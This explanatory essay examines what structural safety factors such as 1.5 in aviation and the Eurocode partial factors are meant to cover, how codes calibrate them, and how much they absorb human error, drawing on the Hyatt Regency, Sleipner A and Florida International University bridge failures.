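Computer models of complex structures count as reliable only if full-scale tests have validated them. So a particular airliner may never have been tested to ultimate load, but the evidence for its strength goes back to tests on something similar. The rule is stricter for helicopters, because the Code of Federal Regulations requires manufacturers to demonstrate ultimate strength by test.

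These tests can expose design errors that a reserve would hide. The FAA expects engineers to compare the measurements with their predictions and investigate any mismatch, even if the structure survives. If the structure fails below the ultimate load, the manufacturer has to find the cause. Stephenson had no such warning about his girders because he had taken his formula from beams about a tenth as long.

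Testing one airframe does not reveal a badly drilled hole in the next. Inspection has to catch such mistakes, and regulators openly plan for them. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 25.571 Damage—tolerance and fatigue evaluation of structure* (FAA, 2022) requires manufacturers to show that fatigue, corrosion, accidental damage and manufacturing defects will not cause a catastrophic failure during the aircraft's operational life, and to establish whatever inspections or other procedures are necessary to prevent one.

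FAA (1998) describes a proposal for timing the first inspection, in which engineers assume that a manufacturing defect has escaped quality control and calculate how long a crack would take to grow from it. If, hypothetically, the crack would become dangerous after 30,000 flights, inspectors have to look well before then. Engineers include the assumed mistake in the calculation as a starting crack and leave the safety factor of 1.5 unchanged. The four sections on the factor, strength, proof and fatigue were still in force in July 2026, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Standards*.

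Testing and inspection are a reason to keep the 1.5 factor today, but they cannot be why engineers chose it. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, trace the figure to the US Army Air Corps, which introduced it in 1930, at first for loads on the tail, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. The FAA dates the basic intent of its proof rule only to the early 1940s. Engineers had also noticed that aircraft with an inferred factor of about 1.5 were flying safely.

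### NASA engineers disagree about what the factor covers

Zipay and colleagues, all current or retired NASA engineers, wrote their paper to correct misconceptions they had met throughout their careers. They say the safety factor covers loads above the limit load, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. They say it does not cover errors in the analysis, poor design or "process escapes", their term for manufacturing faults such as misdrilled holes, wrong fasteners and missing components. If the extra strength prevents a failure in such a case, they call it "merely a serendipitous occurrence".

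One argument is that the safety factor is older than digital computers, so no part of it can be there to correct errors in computer models. This argument is weak because engineers in 1930 also made errors in their hand calculations, and a factor that they had found adequate in practice was adequate despite those errors.

Their better argument is that some spacecraft engineers had begun to use a factor of 2.0 as a reason not to test a structure. The figure had legitimate origins. Early in the Space Shuttle programme, for example, NASA accepted it for modifications to Air Force payloads that had already passed tests to ultimate load. It then spread through the design teams as a general rule for untested structures. Zipay and colleagues call this unacceptable, because a high factor cannot make up for an incorrect analysis, poor quality control or a misunderstanding of how loads travel through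 the structure. This is the effect that Thorburn and MacArthur feared, since the larger factor had replaced the testing that would have found the mistake.

In another NASA account, *White Paper on Factors of Safety*, Raju, Stadler and colleagues (2012) write that the factor is intended to cover uncertainties in how engineers analyse a structure. They say its size should depend on the limits of modelling methods, variation in materials and the quality of workmanship, among other things. They exclude uncertainty about external loads, whereas the other paper lists protection against unexpectedly high loads as the first purpose. They also recommend higher factors for untested hardware, and cite the Goddard Space Flight Center, which asks for a factor of 2.6 on ultimate strength in that case.

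The two papers do agree that a safety factor does not make up for a poor understanding of how a structure works. But engineers at one agency gave nearly opposite accounts of what the same kind of number is for. It is hard to see how designers could tell from the number alone which mistakes they can rely on it to cover.

### Errors that the factor absorbs anyway

These disclaimers do not change how much load the steel can carry, so a safety factor may still absorb mistakes its calculation did not include. In a 1970s history of the factor for the US Air Force, Muller and Schmid concluded that it still covered many contingencies.

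Zipay and colleagues list a 1985 China Airlines flight among the events that the safety factor of 1.5 is there to protect against. The Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific, and the captain left the autopilot on and did not use the rudder to correct the uneven thrust. The aircraft rolled over and dived 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, with forces of up to 5g, before he recovered control. The cause was largely human error, but it reached the structure as a high load, which the factor does cover.

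A badly drilled hole weakens the wing rather than increasing the load on it, but both use up the same reserve. The distinction between them therefore has little basis in mechanics and makes more sense as a rule about who may use the reserve. If faulty holes had already used up part of it, less would have been left for the dive. This is a good reason to tell factories not to rely on the safety factor, even though it will sometimes make up for their errors.

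The board that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Columbia in 2003 took a similar attitude. Tests on metal from one of the rings that attached the boosters to the external tank showed that it was weaker than the design required. The metal was representative of the rings still in use. Although the ring had already flown, the board advised NASA to replace the deficient material and restore the safety factor to 1.4 rather than accept the reduced margin.

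The reply therefore accurately describes what safety factors do, but it gives a designer little to rely on. The JCSS reports that gross errors are a main source of the gap between calculated and observed failure rates, which would not be the case if factors absorbed all of them. How much error they absorb depends partly on how engineers set the factors' values.

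## How design codes chose their margins

For most of the history of structural codes, committees chose safety factors by judgment and adjusted them with experience. In NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, Ellingwood gives the example of a rule that keeps stresses below 60 per cent of the yield stress, a safety factor of 5/3. The rule was a value judgment based on what had worked before, and nobody knew how likely a structure designed to it was to fail.

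### Steel's factor over a century

Ellingwood adds that factors have generally fallen over the past century. One example is the factor for reinforcing steel, the bars inside concrete. *On the edge of structural code development* (Teichgräber, 2024) reports that British engineers used a factor of 2.0 in the early 20th century. In 1939, because the war had made steel scarce, the British Standards Institution reduced it to 1.6 in bending and 1.8 in direct tension. After the war, engineers judged the lower factors reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both.

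American concrete codes also reduced their safety factors, based on figures in the National Bureau of Standards' *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion* (1980). The 1951 code limited the stress in the reinforcing bars to half their yield strength, a safety factor of 2. By the late 1970s, designers multiplied the dead load by 1.4, the live load by 1.7 and the bending strength by 0.9. For a beam with equal dead and live loads, this is the same as a single factor of about 1.7. The Eurocode factors of 1.15 on the bars, 1.35 on the dead load and 1.50 on the live load come to about 1.6 for the same beam.

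| Code | Factor on reinforcing steel |
|---|---|
| Britain, early 20th century | 2.0 |
| Britain, 1939 | 1.6 in bending, 1.8 in direct tension |
| Britain, after the war | 1.7 |
| United States, 1951 | 2.0 |
| United States, late 1970s | about 1.7 |
| Eurocodes | about 1.6 |

The comparison is rough, because committees also changed how they defined the loads and the strength. Still, a beam that needed 200 square millimetres of steel under a factor of 2.0 needs only 160 under 1.6. The British cut of 1939 had nothing to do with mistakes, but if part of the old factor had been compensating for mistakes, the cut reduced that part too, without anyone having to decide to reduce it.

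For structural steel, such as beams and columns, the Eurocode factor on the strength itself is now 1.00, but the steel still has a reserve. Based on the figures in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023), a steel beam is on average about 39 per cent stronger in bending than the code calculation, because mills deliver steel well above its characteristic strength and the bending formula is cautious. Engineers call this kind of reserve hidden safety.

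### Calibration step by step

From the 1970s, researchers replaced much of this judgment with code calibration, which means choosing factors so that new designs reach a target reliability. The target usually comes from old designs. *Load and resistance factor design*, a paper for American steel designers, works through the calculation for a two-span beam and explains that researchers "calibrated" existing designs this way before setting any factors.

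Two hangers are enough to demonstrate the method. The numbers here are invented, and the old code has a single factor of 1.5.

1. Choose typical structures. Both hangers carry 50 kilonewtons. For the first, 40 is the weight of the walkway and 10 is people. For the second, 10 is walkway and 40 is people. The old code requires a characteristic strength of 75 for both.
2. Describe the loads and strengths as distributions. Let all of them be normal, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the average for the walkway's weight, 25 per cent for the largest crowd in 50 years and 8 per cent for the strength of the steel. The loads average their stated values. The characteristic strength is the one that 95 per cent of rods exceed, so the average strength is about 86.3.
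3. Calculate β for each old design. For the first hanger it is (86.3 − 50) / √(6.9² + 2² + 2.5²) = 4.8, and for the second (86.3 − 50) / √(6.9² + 0.5² + 10²) = 3.0.
4. Take the average, 3.9, as the target.
5. Solve for factors that bring both hangers to the target. The first hanger needs a characteristic strength of about 67 and the second about 87. A factor of 1.2 on the walkway's weight and 1.87 on the people gives both results. If the designer also divides the strength by 1.15, the load factors become about 1.05 and 1.63.

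The two hangers together need almost the same strength as before, 154 instead of 150. But their average probability of failure falls from about 1 in 1,400 to about 1 in 20,000, because the old code required too much steel in the first hanger and too little in the second. This is the main argument for calibration, and it holds as long as the distributions describe the hangers people actually build.

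### From a target to a factor

Solving for every structure at once takes a lot of computing. Vrouwenvelder gives a simpler method that treats each quantity separately. For a normal variable, the value to use in design is

x<sub>d</sub> = μ(1 − αβV),

where μ is the average, V is the standard deviation divided by the average, and β is the target. The sensitivity factor α lies between −1 and 1 and expresses how much that quantity contributes to the total uncertainty. It is positive for strengths, so that the design value lies below the average, and negative for loads. The customary Eurocode values are 0.8 for the main strength and −0.7 for the main load.

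The characteristic strength is x<sub>k</sub> = μ(1 − 1.64V), and the partial factor is the characteristic strength divided by the design strength:

γ = x<sub>k</sub> / x<sub>d</sub> = (1 − 1.64V) / (1 − αβV).

For the hanger's steel, with V = 0.08 and a target of 3.8, this is

γ = (1 − 0.131) / (1 − 0.243) = 0.869 / 0.757 = 1.15.

A material with V = 0.15 would need a factor of 1.39. For a load, designers often start from the average, so the factor is 1 + 0.7 × 3.8 × V. The Eurocode's factor of 1.35 on permanent loads corresponds to a V of about 0.13.

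No term in the formula represents mistakes. Laboratories measure V on sound material, and α follows from the relative sizes of the uncertainties. A cautious committee could allow for mistakes by choosing an inflated V. Otherwise, any allowance has to come from β, so it matters how that target was chosen.

### The American load criteria of 1980

Ellingwood led the best-known calibration. In the summer of 1979 he worked with Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and C. Allin Cornell at the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST. The committees for steel, concrete and other materials were moving towards partial factors separately, and might each have chosen different load factors. That would have been awkward in a building with concrete floors on a steel frame, so the four looked for load factors that would suit every material.

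They calculated β for members designed to 1979 specifications in steel, concrete, aluminium, masonry and laminated timber. It ranged from 1.5 for some metal members in tension to more than 7 for certain masonry walls. Many beams and columns fell between 2.5 and 3.0, and the profession generally agreed that these were satisfactory. The group therefore chose targets of 3.0 for dead load with live load or snow, 2.5 when wind was added and 1.75 when an earthquake was added. They wanted the new designs to be "essentially the same, in an overall sense" as the old ones, because codes should change cautiously.

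To find the factors, they minimised the sum

I = Σ p<sub>i</sub>(R<sub>i</sub>* − R<sub>i</sub>)².

Here R<sub>i</sub>* is the strength needed to meet the target exactly in load situation i, R<sub>i</sub> is the strength that the proposed factors would give in that situation, and p<sub>i</sub> is a weight based on how common the situation is. The sum penalises a member that is too strong as much as one that is too weak. The weights were the group's best estimates and were not based on extensive data.

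The best factor for dead load was about 1.10, but the group used 1.2 because they doubted that the profession would accept such a low figure. For steel beams, the best factors were 2.10 on live load and 2.32 on snow. The group chose 1.6 for both to keep the rules simple, and made up the difference with a lower factor on the strength. They set the factor at 1.3 for wind and 1.5 for earthquakes. In representative cases for steel beams, β ranged from about 2.5 to 3.0 with the new factors, compared with 2.1 to 3.1 under the old rules.

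The targets for wind and earthquakes are strangely low if taken literally. A β of 1.75 means a 1 in 25 chance that a member reaches its limit within 50 years. The group suspected that buildings might be safer than these figures implied, because many helpful effects in real buildings were hard to quantify. Since buildings seemed to be performing adequately, the group kept the low targets and left the profession to debate whether to raise them.

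This is a documented case of a calibration carrying forward a reserve that nobody could name or measure. But the reserve came from simplified calculations of wind and earthquake loads, and the group did not attribute any of it to mistakes. Seven years later, Ellingwood himself wrote that errors cause most structural failures.

### What sets the European targets apart

The Eurocode targets depend on the consequences of failure, and homes and offices normally belong to the middle consequence class. Calgaro and Gulvanessian write in *Management of reliability and risk in the Eurocode System* that designers using the first generation of the Eurocodes could move between classes by multiplying the load factors by 0.9 or 1.1.

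| Consequences of failure | Target β, 50 years | Target β, 1 year | Notional failure probability, 50 years | Multiplier on load factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.3 | 4.2 | 5 in 10,000 | 0.9 |
| Medium | 3.8 | 4.7 | 7 in 100,000 | 1.0 |
| High | 4.3 | 5.2 | 9 in 1,000,000 | 1.1 |

The one-year targets are higher only because a structure has less time to fail in one year than in 50. A β of 4.7 means a chance of failure of about 1.3 in a million each year, or roughly 7 in 100,000 over 50 years.

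The classes explain the differences between the targets but not why the middle one is 3.8. One way to choose a target is to find the level of safety with the lowest total cost:

C<sub>tot</sub> = C<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>f</sub>C<sub>f</sub>,

where C<sub>b</sub> is the cost of building, P<sub>f</sub> the probability of failure and C<sub>f</sub> the cost of a failure. Vrouwenvelder points out that the Eurocode targets do not depend on how much extra safety costs, as this theory demands. Nor does the standard say whether economy or human safety determines them. He considers the matter unsolved among code writers.

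Calgaro and Gulvanessian, who both worked on EN 1990, give a more practical justification. The standard rests on the view that the present risks of structural failure are reasonable. They cite 0.14 deaths per million people a year from structural failure in Britain, or seven or eight deaths in a country of 55 million. The comparable rates are 4 for building fires in Australia and 300 for road accidents in the United States. France then valued a life at 0.6 million euros for such purposes, and on that basis the codes' reliability levels would be very high. But the two engineers expected the public to reject the extra collapses that lower levels would bring.

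The European concrete committee had tried to set targets directly in 1978, when it proposed a table of acceptable failure probabilities. These ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, depending on the economic consequences and the number of people in danger. The table proved too sensitive, and the committee left it out of its 1990 model code. By copying accepted practice, committees avoided stating how many deaths were acceptable.

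### The Joint Research Centre's report

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (Vrouwenvelder et al., 2024) to support the second generation of the codes. According to passages Formichi quotes from it, designs with factors of 1.35 and 1.50 meet the target of 3.8 on average, with sufficient accuracy, and experts regarded the values as "a good and acceptable compromise".

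The report also describes a full optimisation, which would lower the factor on permanent loads to 1.20 and raise the factors on variable loads to 1.60 for people and furniture, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. A roof that carries almost nothing but snow would need over 50% more strength. The report advises caution about such a change because its theoretical basis is open to question, its economic consequences could be far-reaching, and the track record of existing buildings gives no urgent reason for it.

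Köhler and colleagues obtained nearly the same factors from 810 design equations, covering nine combinations of material and type of failure under different mixtures of load. Under the existing factors, β ranged from 2.4 to 4.5. The optimised factors cut the standard deviation of β from 0.46 to 0.24 and left its average roughly unchanged. They see the present scatter as a waste of material and an obstacle to sustainable building. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025), in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, describe the European discussion of targets and factors as ongoing.

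The JRC report covers human error only as far as the standard does. It deals mainly with reliability in a narrow sense, which is how partial factors and probabilistic methods handle uncertainty, and EN 1990 explicitly makes no allowance for gross errors. But the track record the report cites as evidence comes from real buildings, and people made mistakes in some of them.

### How an allowance for mistakes could survive calibration

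The risk that Calgaro and Gulvanessian call reasonable is also an observed one, so it includes deaths in buildings where a designer or builder made a mistake. They write that actual failure rates depend mainly on human error. The reliability index β that researchers calculate for the same buildings leaves these mistakes out. Committees therefore approved the old designs based on a record that includes mistakes, then used β to carry them over into new codes. If the old safety factors helped keep that record good by absorbing some mistakes, the new factors should do about the same, even though the calibration doesn't include mistakes.

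The two invented hangers provide a test. Suppose a mistake on site removes a quarter of a hanger's strength. The chances of failure are then:

| Hanger | Old code | Calibrated code |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the walkway's weight | 1 in 130 | 1 in 12 |
| Mostly people | 1 in 10 | 1 in 60 |
| Average of the two | about 5 in 100 | about 5 in 100 |

On average, the calibration leaves the protection against this mistake almost unchanged, but moves it from the first hanger to the other. Because a walkway's weight is so predictable, the extra steel in the first hanger was unnecessary as long as nobody made a mistake. The American calibration shifted strength in the same direction, since the new rules were slightly more conservative where variable loads were large and less conservative where the permanent load dominated. Whether this makes mistakes more dangerous depends on where people make them,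 and a crew is probably no less likely to fit the wrong rod under a heavy floor than under a crowded one.

So the inference holds for the average structure in this example, but it does not show how much of the old reserve was absorbing mistakes. Suppose the old designs in two countries both have a β of 3.8, but one committee had raised its factor after a series of blunders and the other had overestimated the snow. Calibrating new codes to these designs would give both countries the same target and, with the same loads and materials, the same factors. The new reserve would absorb the same mistakes in both, but neither country could tell how much of its reserve it needs for mistakes and how much it could safely give up.

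The old factors may also deserve less credit for the good record than the inference gives them. JCSS's *Target Reliability* lists two controls on the reliability of a structure in practice, which are assumptions about quality management, meant to avoid gross errors, and formal requirements on the probability of failure. If checking and supervision kept the record good, the old factors had few mistakes left to absorb. A committee that copied the factors into a country with weaker supervision would then have copied the less important of the two controls.

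Evidence from Europe weakly supports this. The Eurocodes offer three rules for combining loads, and each country picks one. Köhler and colleagues calculate an average β of 3.74 under one rule and 3.51 and 3.48 under the others. The notional probability of failure is nearly three times as high at 3.48 as at 3.74. After about 20 years, they know of no reports that any of the rules has led to higher failure rates. Perhaps differences of this size matter little when mistakes cause most failures. But collapses are so rare that a real difference could easily go unnoticed.

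Researchers don't agree on whether the average design meets the target. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* reports averages that generally exceed the target, with a large scatter. A JRC study of the values that individual countries had chosen found β from 2.9 to 6.8 for a typical ratio of loads. The results depend on the assumed distributions, the materials and national choices. An allowance for mistakes worth a few tenths of β could not be distinguished from this scatter.

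### What calibration takes for granted

Engineers were examining the logic of calibration almost as soon as the American factors appeared. Ellingwood and Galambos wrote about their criteria in the first issue of the journal *Structural Safety*, and the second issue included J. R. Henderson and David Blockley's *Logical analysis of assumptions in code calibration* (Structurae, *Structural Safety*, 1982).

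The assumption that old designs were satisfactory is easiest to defend for mistakes, because the record of collapses supports it. But a good record doesn't show how much of the reserve was unnecessary. If a walkway has stood for 50 years, its hangers were strong enough, but they may have been twice as strong as they needed to be.

Calibration also relies on distributions that describe the structures as built. Researchers calculate β for a beam with the intended steel and dimensions, so the result is too high for a group in which a few beams contain gross errors. This does little harm when engineers use β only to compare old designs with new ones, since the same omission affects both. It becomes a problem when someone treats a β of 3.8 as a building's actual safety and uses it to decide how much steel to remove.

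The reserve that calibration carries over from the old factors will be about the right size only if people keep making roughly the same kinds of mistakes about as often as they did when those factors established their record. Ellingwood writes that setting factors by judgment works well while technology is stable or changes slowly, and the same condition applies to any allowance for mistakes that calibration carries over. When engineers moved from hand calculation to software, they presumably made fewer arithmetic mistakes, but they could also produce a detailed and wrong analysis of a structure they did not understand. Engineers cannot tell from calibration whether a reserve that suited the old mistakes also suits the new ones, because that depends on how much real mistakes reduce a structure's strength.

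## How large a mistake a margin can absorb

The effect of a mistake depends on how much strength it takes away, and a model of a single member shows how steep the relationship is. Suppose that the member's strength and its load both follow lognormal distributions, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Such quantities never fall below zero, and they vary by percentages rather than by fixed amounts. The reliability index, which restates the failure probability as a number of standard deviations, is then

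β = ln θ / ζ,

where θ is the median strength divided by the median load and ζ is the combined spread of the two. A ζ of 0.25 could come from strengths that vary by about 10 per cent and loads that vary by about 23 per cent. To reach the Eurocode's target of 3.8 over 50 years, ln θ has to be 0.95, which makes θ about 2.6. This is well above the single factor of about 1.6 to which the partial factors are equivalent, because designers apply those to a cautiously low strength and a cautiously high load, not to medians.

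A mistake that leaves a fraction k of the intended strength multiplies θ by k, so the index becomes

β = 3.8 + 4 ln k.

| Strength left | β | Probability of failure in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.8 | 0.00007 |
| 80% | 2.9 | 0.002 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 0.04 |
| 30% | −1.0 | 0.85 |

A member that has lost a fifth of its strength is about 25 times as likely to fail as a sound one, but 998 out of 1,000 such members still stand after 50 years. Of members that have lost 70 per cent of their strength, only 15 out of 100 last that long. Two mistakes that each leave a member with 60 per cent of its strength will together leave it with 36 per cent, raising its probability of failure from 4 per cent with either mistake alone to about 61 per cent.

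*Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023) reviews the more elaborate versions that researchers have built over decades. An early model by Rackwitz treated mistakes as extra random variation. Bosshard objected that a mistake can also invalidate the formulas for how the structure behaves. The same objection applies here, because a model that represents every mistake as lost strength leaves out failures by a mechanism nobody foresaw.

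### More strength or fewer mistakes

Now suppose that 1 per cent of members contain a mistake. If it leaves 60 per cent of their strength, the overall probability of failure is

0.99 × 0.00007 + 0.01 × 0.04 ≈ 0.0005,

and the mistakes account for about 85 per cent of it. The next table compares this case with smaller and larger mistakes, and shows what happens if engineers change the strength of every member or halve the number of mistakes.

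| Failures per 100,000 members | Mistake leaves 80% | Mistake leaves 60% | Mistake leaves 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 9 | 47 | 850 |
| 20% more strength | 0.4 | 7 | 610 |
| Half as many mistakes | 8 | 27 | 430 |
| 20% less strength | 200 | 370 | 1,150 |

When mistakes leave members with 60 per cent of their strength, adding 20 per cent more strength cuts failures about sevenfold, while halving the number of mistakes cuts them by less than half. Removing 20 per cent of the strength multiplies failures by eight. When mistakes leave 30 per cent, halving their number is clearly better than adding strength. The two measures are about equally good at 37 per cent, where the median strength of the faulty members roughly equals the median load. Above that point, extra steel prevents many failures because many faulty members are only slightly too weak, but below it most are far too weak for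 20 per cent to help.

The size of the margin also depends on how predictable the load is. If ζ were 0.15 instead of 0.25, a θ of only 1.8 would give the same β of 3.8. A mistake that left 60 per cent of the strength would then cause failure about 35 times in 100 instead of 4. Two members with the same notional reliability can therefore differ greatly in how well they tolerate mistakes.

So which camp is right depends on how large the undetected mistakes are. An engineer has good reason to trust the margin to cover a slightly inferior batch of steel, but good reason to want a second person to check the drawings for a slab without reinforcement.

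### Which mistakes get past a check

Halving the number of mistakes is a crude way to represent checking, because it assumes checkers miss large mistakes as often as small ones. In *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering* (2014), de Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri simulated engineers designing a concrete beam for an office building. They split the work into tasks, such as looking up a requirement or calculating a formula, and gave each task a chance of going wrong and a range of possible errors. The chance of a mistake in a calculation ranged from about 3 in 100,000 if it was routine to 2 in 100 if it required new thinking. They then simulated the design many times and tested each beam against its load.

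When designers checked only their own work, 85 per cent of the designs had no error in the amount of steel in the top of the beam. A supervisor's check raised this to 89 per cent. The check removed only about a quarter of the faulty designs, but these included nearly all the ones with far too little steel, so the probability of failure fell by a factor of three to four for a beam in a frame and about five for a single beam. Experienced designers made fewer mistakes overall but no fewer of the dangerous ones, and the probability of failure hardly changed.

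The three engineers say their error rates are subjective and their results are useful only for comparing ways of working. Still, the comparison suggests that a check that halves the number of mistakes could cut failures by much more than half. This holds only if the checker can recognise an implausible result, since the simulated supervisor compared each design with what seemed realistic. Such a check would not have helped with the Dee Bridge, whose girders looked right to everyone.

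Thoft-Christensen calculated the average strength that gives the lowest expected total cost when some structures contain a gross error. He assumed that a structure's cost rises in proportion to its average strength and that a failure costs 20 times as much as the structure. If quality control keeps the share of structures with gross errors below 2 per cent, the best strength barely changes, whatever the size of the errors. At 5 per cent it rises markedly, but only for errors of moderate size, which agrees with the table above. Even then, ignoring errors altogether would raise the expected total cost by at most 15 per cent. Thoft-Christensen concluded that, under these assumptions, the possibility of gross errors should not influence the choice of partial factors.

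That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on the cost assigned to a collapse. If a stronger and a weaker design cost nearly the same in total, the weaker one saves money on steel but is more likely to collapse. Someone who thinks the cost assigned to a collapse is too low would choose the stronger one.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

Official investigations of three well-known failures let us express the size of the mistake as a ratio. At the Hyatt Regency hotel, the critical part was the connection where a steel rod from the roof passed through a beam under the walkway, with a nut and washer below holding the beam up. Engineers built and tested copies of this connection for the National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982).

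The designers originally drew a single rod running from the roof through the fourth-floor beam to the second-floor beam. The connection on that drawing could carry about 91 kilonewtons, 60 per cent of the 151 that the Kansas City code required.

The steel fabricator then replaced the single rod with two, one from the roof to the fourth-floor beam and another from that beam to the second floor. The fourth-floor connection now had to hold up both walkways, which doubled its load and raised the required strength to 302 kilonewtons. As built, it could carry only about 83, or 27 per cent of that. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect had all stamped the drawings that showed the change.

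The investigators estimated that at most 63 people were on the two walkways when they fell. On the busiest span, their weight was about an eighth of the crowd load that designers had to allow for. The most heavily loaded connection carried 95 kilonewtons, of which 84 came from the weight of the walkways. The hotel had been open for about a year, and the walkways had presumably survived that long only because they had never held many people at once.

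The investigators also concluded that the original single-rod connection would have held that evening's load. The margin could therefore have absorbed the designers' mistake alone, but not both the designers' and the fabricator's mistakes. In the model, the designers' mistake alone leads to failure in about 4 cases out of 100, and the two mistakes together lead to failure in about 92.

### Sleipner A

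In August 1991, the concrete base of the Norwegian gas platform Sleipner A sank in a fjord while its builders were lowering it to receive the deck. The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells, with small triangular spaces called tricells where the cells met. Water filled the tricells and pressed on their walls, and one wall gave way. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) describes the failure, which Collins and Vecchio had studied for the firm that designed the structure.

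The wall failed under about 65 metres of water. It should have withstood 70 metres safely, and with a safety factor of 1.5 it should not have failed below 105 metres. It therefore had about 62 per cent of the required strength.

The designers had misjudged both the stress on the wall and the wall's strength. Their computer model underestimated the shear stresses (the stresses that make one part of the concrete slide past another) by 47 per cent, according to SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute. The strength rules in the Norwegian concrete code of 1977 greatly overestimated how much the compression in the wall would help it resist shear, and predicted failure only at 120 metres. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* reported that an investigation by Statoil, the platform's owner, also found badly detailed reinforcement and a joint that nobody had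 designed separately. According to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), the builder came to the same main conclusion and confirmed the causes with a full-scale trial of eight test sections.

The design had gone through expensive and very formal quality assurance. Software examined several thousand locations under several hundred load cases and listed the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. The same software had underestimated the load and overestimated the strength at the ends of the tricell walls, so it did not list them, and the engineers had no reason to check the place that failed.

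Designers of these platforms cannot simply add concrete, because a base with walls that are too thick may not float or may be unstable under tow. They use low safety factors and rely on careful work. The designers trusted the calculation enough to specify one set of walls at 490 millimetres rather than 500. Engineers went back to the hand methods of the slide-rule era for the replacement, and had built most of it before the new computer results were ready.

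The margin was almost enough, since the wall needed only about 8 per cent more strength to withstand 70 metres of water. Collins and his co-authors calculated that it would have withstood about 20 metres more water if the steel ties in the lower part of the wall had extended higher, or if the bars across the joint had been about half a metre longer. Either change would have taken it past 70 metres with the computer error still in the design. The platform would then have gone to sea, and quite possibly nobody would have discovered the error.

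### The bridge at Florida International University

On 15 March 2018, a pedestrian bridge under construction at Florida International University fell onto traffic, five days after contractors set its main span in place. One worker and five people in vehicles died. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the probable cause was errors in the calculated load and strength of one joint.

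The bridge was a concrete truss with a single row of sloping members between the deck and a canopy. Near the north end, one of these members pushed sideways on the deck, and only steel bars and friction kept it from sliding. The designers underestimated the sliding force by about 46 per cent, so the real force was nearly twice the calculated one. They also overestimated the joint's resistance by about 20 per cent. If they had sized the joint so that its calculated resistance just matched the calculated force, it would have had about 45 per cent of the strength it needed. The shortage of steel was even larger, because the joint had 4.8 square inches of reinforcing steel across it and a government check after the collapse found that it needed about 13 square inches more.

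One of the designers' mistakes was to apply a safety factor in the wrong direction. The weight of the bridge pressed the joint together, which helped it resist sliding. A designer should assume a low value for a load that helps, in this case 0.90 times the weight. These designers instead multiplied the weight by 1.25, the factor for harmful loads, and also counted the weight of a crowd that would not always be there. Using the wrong factor made the joint look stronger than it was.

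The American bridge code has an extra margin of 5 per cent for structures with only one path for the load. The designers left it out because they judged that the bridge had alternative paths. According to the NTSB, they were wrong, but 5 per cent would have made little difference to a joint with less than half the strength it needed.

Engineers had several chances to catch the error. One of the designers' computer models put the sliding force at about 2,000 kips (thousands of pounds), while the models they relied on put it at less than 1,000. Investigators could not find out why the designers ignored the higher figure. The outside firm that reviewed the design had cut its price from $110,000 to $61,000 and its schedule from ten weeks to seven. Its engineer suggested analysing the joints, but the firm and the designers did not agree on the time or money for it. The joint cracked loudly on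 24 February, when the span first carried its own weight. In the days before the collapse, some cracks were more than 40 times as wide as engineers usually accept.

The joint at the other end of the span had an even higher ratio of load to calculated strength, and it did not fail. The concrete beam beneath it was 42 inches wide instead of 24, and this added strength, which the designers had not intended, absorbed a mistake that was at least as large by calculation.

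### The ratios compared

| Part | Strength as a share of the requirement | Failure probability in the model | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyatt Regency, fourth-floor connections | 27% | 0.92 | failed after about a year |
| Florida bridge, north joint | about 45% | 0.27 | failed within three weeks of first carrying the span |
| Hyatt Regency, third-floor connections | 53% | 0.10 | stood |
| Hyatt Regency, connection as first drawn | 60% | 0.04 | nobody built it |
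| Sleipner A, tricell wall | 62% | 0.03 | failed five metres short of the planned depth |

These shares make the parts look slightly better than they were, because they compare actual strength with the minimum requirement, and a sound part is usually stronger than the minimum. The shares also come from codes with different safety factors.

The model does worst on Sleipner A, where it gives a failure probability of only 3 per cent, because its assumption about loads is wrong for that case. A floor seldom holds the full crowd that its designers allowed for, but the platform's builders were going to apply almost exactly the design load. When the load is known, a factor of 1.5 covers a loss of up to a third of the strength. At the Hyatt Regency, by contrast, a good part of the protection came from designing for a larger crowd than ever came.

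All three of the structures that failed lacked more than a third of the strength they needed. A somewhat larger margin would have prevented the failure at Sleipner A. At the Hyatt Regency, the connections would have had to be more than three and a half times as strong to meet the code, and no committee would set a safety factor large enough to cover that shortfall.

### What surveys of failures count

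Ren and colleagues report that many studies attribute between 60 and 90 per cent of structural failures to human error. The Ship Structure Committee's *The Role of Human Error in Design, Construction, and Reliability* (1994) similarly calls human and organisational error the major contributor to unreliability in ships and offshore structures. Thoft-Christensen cites a study of 120 building failures in which more than 60 per cent resulted from a lack of experience. In about half of the cases, the main cause was that someone had not understood the relevant design concept, such as the need to stop a beam from buckling sideways.

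The range is wide partly because researchers define error differently. If an error is anything that existing knowledge could have prevented, nearly every failure involves one, and the British Bragg Report found hardly any failures caused by a problem beyond the technology of the day. Ren and colleagues also criticise investigators for stopping once they find a human error, without asking what caused it. A checker who had too little time and a designer who misread a table may both be recorded as human error, although they need different remedies.

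The surveys also don't show how many of these failures a larger safety factor would have prevented. As with the hangers, that depends on how large the mistakes were.

### Calculated and observed failure rates

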